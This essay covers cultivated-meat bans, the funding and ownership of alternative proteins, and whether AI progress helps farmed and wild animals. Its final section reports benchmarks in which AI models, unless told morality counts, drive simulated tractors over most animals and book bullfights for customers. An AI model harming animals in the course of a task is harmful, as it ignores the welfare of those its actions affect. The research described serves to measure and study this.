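The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, South Dakota's lasts until at least June 2030, and the other five are permanent. A person who grows or sells cultivated meat in Mississippi risks a $500 fine and three months in jail. Mississippi has also banned cultivated dairy. Nebraska treats cultivated meat as "adulterated" food, according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026). Louisiana has passed a ban that will apply only if the US Supreme Court rules such bans constitutional, according to Stone, Christopherson and Whitest in *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*.

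Producers of cell-cultured meat have had little success challenging state bans in court so far. They argue that federal poultry inspection law prevents states from imposing their own requirements on approved plants. In January 2026 a federal court in Texas rejected this argument because a complete ban on sales doesn't tell a plant how to operate. In March a federal appeals court refused to suspend Florida's ban while the case continued, and thought federal law probably did not override it. Both cases continue on other grounds, which in Florida means deciding whether the ban unlawfully restricts trade between states. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicts that other states will follow Florida's example.

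Bans on cultivated meat are a serious problem for the idea that a better product will succeed on its own. Cultivated meat is easy to ban for now because it needs large, visible equipment and few people want it yet. A popular product would be harder to ban, but cultivated meat cannot become popular where nobody may sell it. *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (Scott-Reid, 2025) reports that some ranchers oppose the bans, which gives producers potential allies in rural states.

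Plant-based products have better legal protection. About 23 states regulate labels on alternative proteins, and many require words such as "vegan" or "lab-grown" next to words such as "burger". In January 2026 a federal court struck down Texas's rules on plant-based labels for violating free speech, partly because the existing labels were not misleading.

### Who would own it, and who should pay

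If cultivated meat becomes cheap only when grown in very large sterile tanks, which suit very large companies, a few firms with patented cells and growth media may supply much of the world's meat. This would conflict with defensive accelerationism's emphasis on decentralisation. *On the Intertwining of Cellular Agriculture and Animal Agriculture* adds that the cultivated meat industry has been connected to the conventional meat industry from the start. Tyson and Cargill, two of the largest American meat companies, invested early in the company that became Upside Foods.

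The meat industry is already concentrated. Four companies slaughter about 85 percent of the grain-fed cattle in the United States, so cultivated meat might only change which firms dominate. Meat companies that invest in cultivated meat could have less interest in banning it, but they might also use their investment to slow its development and protect their slaughterhouses. Public research that published cell lines and recipes for growth medium would make it easier for smaller firms to compete. Plant-based foods fit Buterin's ideal much better, since anyone with a kitchen can make tofu or a bean burger. Who produces the alternatives makes no difference to chickens as long as fewer people eat chickens. Two of Buterin's aims conflict here, and someone who cares mainly about animals could reasonably accept some concentration.

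Governments, charities and investors put about $881 million into alternative proteins in 2025, while the world spends roughly $200 million a year on farmed animal welfare. Critics within the animal movement also doubt that cultivated meat deserves its share of this funding, because it may mostly attract people who would otherwise buy plant-based meat. If 100 people each buy a cultivated chicken fillet and 70 of them would otherwise have bought a plant-based one, the purchases replace only 30 chicken fillets.

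The evidence on this point is limited. Peter Slade (2018) found that people who liked the idea of plant-based burgers also tended to like the idea of cultivated ones. Christopher Bryant and Hermes Sanctorum (2021) found a similar overlap, but also some people who might accept only cultivated meat. In an American YouGov poll, 13 percent of respondents expected to prefer cultivated meat even if it matched ordinary meat in taste, nutrition and cost.

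Supporters answer that plant-based meat may never satisfy everyone, so having no alternative would be risky. They also argue that much of the money and expertise would not move to a better cause. A tissue engineer is unlikely to retrain as a soya specialist, and an investor seeking a profit will not give the same sum to a charity that campaigns against cages. Green Queen's *Global Sales of Plant-Based Food Grew by 3% in 2025* (2026) reports that venture capital investors are losing interest in the sector anyway. The objection is therefore strongest for charities, which can choose freely between cultivated meat, plant-based products and campaigns. They should pay for studies of who would buy cultivated meat, and what those people eat now, before funding more work on it.

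### Ending farming without a moral decision

In 2022, an animal advocate worried that substitutes might end factory farming without any moral decision, as cars replaced working horses. The advocate's premise was that people can probably end factory farming for food only once. If they did so because they had come to think it was wrong, they would be making a real sacrifice for animals, but they would lose that opportunity if cheap substitutes ended it first. A government could still ban factory farms afterwards, but the ban would require no sacrifice from voters and would be little evidence of their values.

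Their motives could matter later because people also farm or breed animals for fur, dyes, medicines, experiments and the pet trade, and cheap alternatives to meat would replace none of these uses. New uses may also appear. The advocate imagined farms that supply replacement organs, insects for making semiconductors, or animal neurons for computers. If one of these industries became profitable, a society that had never rejected animal farming in principle would have little reason to stop it, and the industry could grow larger than animal farming is today.

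Success through technology might also set a bad precedent. People could learn to wait until doing the right thing is cheaper and more pleasant than the alternative, which may never happen for some moral problems. They might also overestimate their own moral progress, since a person who has never wanted to eat a chicken doesn't have to resist any temptation to harm one. Those who find the argument persuasive often cite the abolition of slavery in the British Empire as evidence that moral change does not have to wait for technology. Historians such as Seymour Drescher think abolition went against Britain's economic interests.

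The first problem with the argument is that, at the current rate of slaughter, a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of more than 800 billion land animals in return for an uncertain improvement in human character. Moral persuasion alone might also never end factory farming. One critic compared the argument to opposing police patrols because fear of arrest doesn't teach criminals that crime is wrong. Victims of crime would rightly object, and the same objection applies to leaving animals in cages.

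Cheap substitutes may also make it easier for people to sympathise with animals, because eating meat gives them a motive to think that animals feel little. Boyka Bratanova and colleagues (2011) described an unfamiliar animal, the tree kangaroo, to volunteers, and those who read that local people ate it judged it less capable of suffering. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that people who expected to eat meat a few minutes later attributed fewer mental abilities to the animals it came from. These experiments measured small, immediate changes in opinion, so they do not show that a society that gave up meat would come to care about animals in general. A study by the Sentience Institute found that people who learned about animal-free food technology became less opposed to animal farming, perhaps because they thought the problem would be solved anyway.

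Readers' replies along these lines changed the advocate's mind. The advocate now thinks people should speed up alternative proteins, then put much more effort into moral and legal campaigns once substitutes have replaced about 70 to 80 percent of factory farming. At that stage, most people would have little to lose from a ban, but enough farms would remain for a ban to be a real decision. Campaigners for horses had no such opportunity because engines replaced horses too quickly.

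This compromise is better than either extreme, but the 70 percent threshold may never be reached. At UCLA, a free and convenient substitute reduced the share of meat by only about seven percentage points. Campaigners also have work to do before that point. *Cultivated meat and ‘technological solutionism’*, which defends the technology, argues that inventions have weakened animal industries more often than activists have, but that activists are still needed to win public research money, resist bans and eventually persuade voters to tax or outlaw slaughtered meat. It adds that even a low rate of adoption would spare billions of animals. If substitutes replaced 5 percent of the land animals that people eat, about 4 billion fewer would die each year, though the reduction would be somewhat smaller if cheaper meat led other people to eat more of it.

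Legislators can also protect animals from new uses while the old ones continue. In 2024 Washington and California banned octopus farming, although neither state had a commercial octopus farm. They acted partly out of concern for the octopuses and met little resistance because no local business yet depended on farming them. The same approach could work for insects or for animals bred to supply organs, as long as campaigners act before workers and investors depend on those industries.

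## Whether faster AI would help animals

AI could shorten the research behind alternative proteins, so some animal advocates welcome rapid progress in AI. Others expect farms to gain more from it than animals do. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three policies:

- *Speeding up AI in general* means building more capable models as soon as possible and expecting animals to share in the benefits.
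- *Steering AI towards uses that spare animals* means putting money, data and computing power into particular applications, such as finding a cheaper growth medium for cultivated meat.
- *Slowing AI until its values include animals* means holding back the most capable models until people can rely on them to take animals' interests into account.

Defensive accelerationism supports steering, because it holds that people should choose which technologies come first. Effective accelerationism supports speeding up AI in general, whereas Buterin now wants to slow the race to build data centres. His soft pause would also slow AI, but only for a year or two. If a pause ended only when AI had the right values towards animals, somebody would have to decide which values are right, and Buterin would probably distrust anyone with that power.

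Steering AI development is compatible with slowing it. A campaigner could support a pause on the largest models and still use existing ones to design a better plant-based cheese.

### What AI could do for meat substitutes

Jamie Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, suggests that AI could make cultivated meat cheaper than conventional meat within a few years. Harris thinks this might be possible even without transformative AI, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Software can already help predict which mixture of plant proteins will have the texture of meat, or which microbes will produce a particular milk protein. These problems have an enormous number of possible answers, and a good model can rule out most of them before anyone runs an experiment.

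Experiments would still take time with faster AI. Suppose a project takes six years, half of it spent on planning and analysis and half on growing cells and testing the results. If AI did the planning and analysis ten times as fast, the project would take 3.3 years. Robots could shorten the lab work, but someone would still have to build the factories afterwards.

People eat roughly a million tonnes of meat a day. Growing 1 percent of that would take about 1,900 of the 262,000-litre tanks that Negulescu and colleagues modelled, if each litre yielded 200 grams of meat and each batch took ten days.

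AI can cut the costs of ordinary farms too, through automation, cheaper equipment and better breeding. If ordinary chicken costs $4 per kilogram and cultivated chicken costs $20, the cost of cultivated chicken has to fall by 80 percent to match, or by 90 percent if AI also halves the cost of ordinary chicken.

Supporters of substitutes reply that substitutes have more room to improve than farmed meat. An animal uses much of its feed to move and grow bones, and breeders cannot eliminate this entirely. In Toby Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), the discussion thread for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald argues that farmed meat is approaching the limits of how cheap, tasty and convenient it can be, while other foods are not. Grunewald expects a point after which technology makes it cheaper to treat animals well.

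Cultivated meat has less of an advantage over animals that convert feed efficiently. Farmed shrimp can gain a kilogram on less than two kilograms of feed, so cultivated shrimp might never be cheaper than farmed. AI might therefore help cultivated meat replace beef long before it replaces shrimp, although a tonne of shrimp contains far more animals than a tonne of beef.

Price may also matter less if AI makes people much richer. A person who could buy a year's supply of either kind of meat for about $10 would choose the one they preferred, and most people now prefer meat from animals. In a post included in *Best of*, a selection from the same debate, Hannah McKay argues that very capable AI would not necessarily make cultivated meat a success. Regulators, politicians or shoppers could reject it even if the science succeeded.

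Someone who gives cultivated meat an 80 percent chance of becoming technically possible and, if it does, a 70 percent chance of displacing factory farming should put the chance of both at 56 percent. Someone who agrees with the first estimate but lowers the second to 40 percent should put it at 32 percent. AI researchers may know a lot about whether cultivated meat is technically possible, but whether it displaces factory farming depends on how people eat and vote.

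Great wealth could also improve farms without replacing them, since roomier barns would cost a negligible share of anyone's income. But American retailers already refuse to pay about a cent per egg to avoid killing male chicks. Wealth would make welfare laws easier to pass but probably wouldn't make them unnecessary.

### Planning for a world nobody can predict

Some people who expect the most from AI think the question is badly posed. They argue that an AI better than people at all mental work would replace farm managers, lobbyists and campaigners as well as food scientists. They therefore find it odd to predict that such an AI will make cultivated meat cheap but that politics will stay the same and the farm lobby will still get it banned. On this view, either AI progress stalls and advocates should carry on much as before, or the world becomes so strange that factory farms are unlikely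 to survive.

This is a good objection to forecasts that change one technology and leave everything else alone. But it rules out the cases in between too quickly, because laws and contracts can outlast their purpose. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, point out that the US agriculture department has to buy surplus farm products. A rule like that could keep farms profitable even if hardly anyone wanted the meat.

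Vaintrob and West wrote their review in about three days at the request of Anima International, an animal charity. They tentatively concluded that radical changes to animal welfare work are not yet warranted. They expect AI to transform the world, perhaps by 2035, but they found few projects whose effects would predictably survive that transformation. They argue that advocates should count only the benefits that come before it, unless there is a specific reason to expect a benefit to last.

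One simple way to account for AI when estimating a reform's value is to assume that the reform has a 10 percent chance of becoming irrelevant each year. It then has a 59 percent chance of still mattering after 5 years, 35 percent after 10 and 12 percent after 20. When Vaintrob and West applied a discount for AI to an estimate of Anima International's work in Poland, the median time that companies' promises stayed relevant fell from 37 years to 9. They consider the method too simple but better than ignoring AI.

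Lewis Bollard, who directs grants to farmed animal charities, questioned how much those charities discount the future. He listed six ways the world might look in 2050 and asked whether McDonald's promise to use cage-free eggs would still matter. It would not if people had become digital minds, stopped eating eggs, or stopped going to McDonald's. But it could still matter if McDonald's survived a radical transformation, if AI changed the world only as much as the internet did, or if very capable AI never arrived. Bollard did not think these last three cases were clearly less likely than the others.

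West replied that companies already use a 40 percent rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon such promises, and that the overthrow of the economic order would be an even better excuse. A McDonald's that ran without people would probably also buy from farms that had replaced cages with something more profitable, and possibly crueller. West has a point about the promise, but Bollard's more ordinary futures deserve some weight, which they get from a yearly discount but not from ignoring everything after a fixed date.

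Harris is more insistent that advocates should respond now, and thinks that carrying on as usual is clearly the wrong answer for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. The options include:

- choosing campaigns that pay off quickly, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt better slaughter methods;
- preparing the way for cultivated meat, for example by preventing an EU-wide ban or making sure it meets religious dietary rules;
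- influencing the values of AI models and the people who build them;
- saving money and training staff so that charities can react quickly;
- moving into AI safety, or into protecting AI models that might themselves be able to suffer.

Harris reaches a different conclusion from Vaintrob and West, but all three want advocates to pay attention to how soon a campaign will help animals, and to build organisations that can change course. Harris based the case for urgency partly on AI models that could complete hour-long tasks about half the time. Today's models handle much longer tasks, which strengthens the case for quick results but does not make it easier to choose long-term projects.

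### When farms and campaigners have the same tools

Farms and meat companies can use almost every AI tool that animal advocates can. A model that can design a better growth medium for cultivated meat can also design cheaper animal feed, and one that can write campaign material can also write meat advertisements. The argument from asymmetry is that these companies have more money, more data and a stronger incentive to use AI than advocates do, so AI progress that isn't directed towards either side favours the companies.

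Livestock and seafood producers have far more money than the animal movement. *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI* (Kankyoku, 2026) puts the movement's funding at about $300 million a year worldwide. The US government alone gave livestock and seafood producers 25 times as much in subsidies in 2023. Companies also own the barns where the most useful data comes from, and some share it. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a data company, accusing it of helping chicken, pork and turkey processors exchange sensitive information. A company that uses AI to cut its feed bill earns the money back directly, whereas a charity that spares animals has to ask donors for more.

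Unequal resources alone do not prove that AI will make matters worse for animals. If AI made every dollar ten times as effective, the industry would still have 25 times the power of its critics, as it does now. The balance would shift toward the industry only if companies gained by a larger factor than advocates did. Companies' data and incentives make a larger gain plausible, but it depends on how the AI is used.

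Persuasion is one area where advocates might gain more. Volunteers talk to strangers in the street about veganism, but Kankyoku notes that one worldwide group had counted fewer promising conversations over several years than the number of people added to the world's population in a day. At $5 a conversation, $300 million pays for 60 million conversations. If an AI can hold one for a cent, the same money pays for 30 billion, or more than three for every person alive. People's attention would then be the limit, and a richer opponent couldn't buy much more of it. However, people who like meat may believe adverts for it more readily, or ignore both sides.

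Checking whether companies keep their animal welfare promises is a better opportunity. An AI could read thousands of annual reports and supplier lists to find companies that have missed their cage-free deadlines. Companies already know whether they have kept their promises, so they would gain little from the same tool. It therefore fits the test for a defensive technology, which is that it helps protectors more even when both sides have it. But the tool works only on published information, and a company that expects scrutiny may publish less.

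Another reply is that meat companies want profit rather than suffering, so the incentives that now favour farms would lead them to switch to substitutes if those became cheaper to make. Tyson and Cargill have already invested in cultivated meat. The asymmetry could then reverse, though probably not soon. Until substitutes are cheaper, faster progress is likely to help existing farms, and more animals may pass through them.

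Animal charities may also receive more money. Kankyoku expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public within a couple of years, which would give some employees large sums to donate. Even a small fraction of the donations from Anthropic's staff could multiply the movement's budget several times. The movement would then depend on the success of AI companies, and its leaders might find it harder to call for a pause in AI development.

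Speeding up AI in general is therefore unlikely to help animals in the near term. Steering AI toward particular uses is more likely to help, provided that advocates choose uses that would not benefit farms as much. For example, publishing research data on substitutes for animal products would help many small companies at once and give chicken farmers little they could use.

### The 2026 debate

In March 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) that goes well for humans will probably go well for animals. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, but the organisers left the term undefined. They took "probably" to mean a 70 percent chance. Users placed themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and many explained their choice in Tremlett's thread.

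The organisers published the final vote as a chart on 30 March. Steven Rouk, a participant, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side, with clusters of votes around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a gap around "mostly agree". The voters were readers of one forum who chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what experts in general think. But it is evidence against the idea that people who follow both subjects expect AI to solve the problem by itself.

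Many sceptics pointed to history. Kevin Xia and others argued that technology has mostly been bad for animals so far, and saw no strong reason to expect AGI to be different in futures that still resemble the present. OscarD replied that people accept cruelty mainly because avoiding it requires some sacrifice. If AI removed the need for sacrifice, OscarD argued, the treatment of animals would depend on what people ultimately value, and more people want animals to do well than to suffer.

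Peter Wildeford saw two meanings in the statement. It could mean that whatever makes AGI good for humans also makes it good for animals. He doubted this, because developers may train AI to imitate the values people had in 2025. It could also mean that in any future where humans do well, animals probably will too. He thought this more likely, because a richer, mostly digital or spacefaring society would have less use for factory farms.

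Jim Buhler thought no one should believe either answer, and objected to crediting AI safety with ending farming. An AI that killed everyone would also end farming, so preventing that would let farming continue, at least for a time. This is no reason to let people die, but it does mean that protecting people from AI does not in itself help animals.

Tristan Katz gave a 20 percent chance of a good outcome, fearing that AI would replace human decisions and lock in today's values. Katz called this a "terrible gamble" that humanity should not take, which is an argument for slowing down. Someone could also agree with the debate statement and still want a pause, because the statement assumes that AGI goes well for humans and leaves open how likely that is.

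Several voters thought the answer should depend on wild animals, which far outnumber farmed ones. *Best of* reports that Simon Eckerström Liedholm, who wrote about wild animals, put the chance of a good outcome at 30 percent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, parasites and disease even where people leave them alone, and nobody yet knows how to help most of them without harming others. Wild Animal Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on their welfare, expects AI to speed up monitoring and mathematical modelling sooner than fieldwork, because software cannot do physical tasks such as taking blood from a wild bird. Conservationists and animal rights advocates might object if large-scale intervention suddenly became possible, since both generally prefer to leave nature alone. People might also carry wild animals to other planets, which could multiply their suffering. Vaintrob and West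 think wild animals are more likely than farmed ones to exist in large numbers after AI transforms the world, since people keep wild animals because they are attached to nature, not for profit.

### Measuring concern for animals in AI models

Slowing AI until it values animals would require a way to tell when it does. Researchers have begun to build tests for this, but the results vary greatly with the wording of the task.

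*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 percent as morally wrong. They judged the use of animals for fur wrong more often (49 percent) than their use for meat (28 percent), much as people in Western societies do. Calling few of the statements wrong does not prove that a model disregards suffering, since many thoughtful people also think wearing leather is acceptable.

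Other tests examine what models do when they can act. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. The best model avoided harmful attractions, such as bullfights and orca shows, 64.7 percent of the time and the worst about 19 percent, compared with 65 percent for choosing at random. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cared about people, animals and places, the avoidance rate rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

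Comparing the models with chance makes them look worse than it should. The researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the customer's request best, so a human travel agent might well have chosen it too. The effect of the company's description is stronger evidence, because the trips and requests stayed the same when the description changed.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals. Nine models directed tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units out of about 200. The tractors had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without killing anything. Each model played under two sets of instructions. One set said that morality would count towards the score, without defining it, and the other did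 not mention morality.

Five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6 percent of the animals they met when given the moral instruction, but all six killed more than 84 percent without it. All nine models could operate the controls, since they avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor. Adding to the moral instruction four lines about how the tractor worked raised one model's kill rate from 3 to 18 percent and another's from 4 to 39 percent.

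These results matter for farms because the farm's owner would normally write the model's instructions. A model that spares animals when asked to behave morally may ignore their welfare when a pig company asks only for cheaper pork. Developers could add an instruction that customers cannot remove, but a customer could then switch to an open-weight model without one.

The tests also give conflicting results, so a regulator who relied on only one could easily approve the wrong model. Of the four models that took both the travel test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the first and worst on the second. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals, while in the tractor test, every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. Perhaps the models treated farmed animals as the farmer's property.

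Training can increase an AI model's concern for animals, at least for a while. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a small model trained on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked AI with compassion scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animals. The same model trained instead on questions and compassionate answers scored 40 percent. But the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the difference in format may not explain the whole gap. After further training on 5,000 ordinary examples about other subjects, both versions scored about 52 percent.

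*Assert, don't describe* (2026) varied ten features of the wording in training passages about animal welfare, one at a time, and found that nine changed a small model's stance. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* ranked Claude Opus 4.6 best among commercial models and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, worst. Faunalytics attributes the improvement to an instruction about harm to animals that Anthropic added to its training principles, though other changes between the two versions could also explain it.

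Vaintrob and West doubt that today's training will shape much more powerful models, whose developers may use entirely different methods. Competition could also matter more than values, as it often does on farms today. A narrow value could also backfire, since an AI with fixed beliefs about how farmers should keep hens might preserve egg farms after people no longer needed them.

They therefore prefer to teach AI general moral concern instead of rules about particular animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh offer some support for this approach, since their model's responses also showed more compassion towards people, even though the training documents never mentioned them. But nobody has yet shown that such concern persists through the full training of a leading model and under instructions from customers who don't want it. Until someone does, a pause that depended on AI having the right values towards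 animals would have no clear end.
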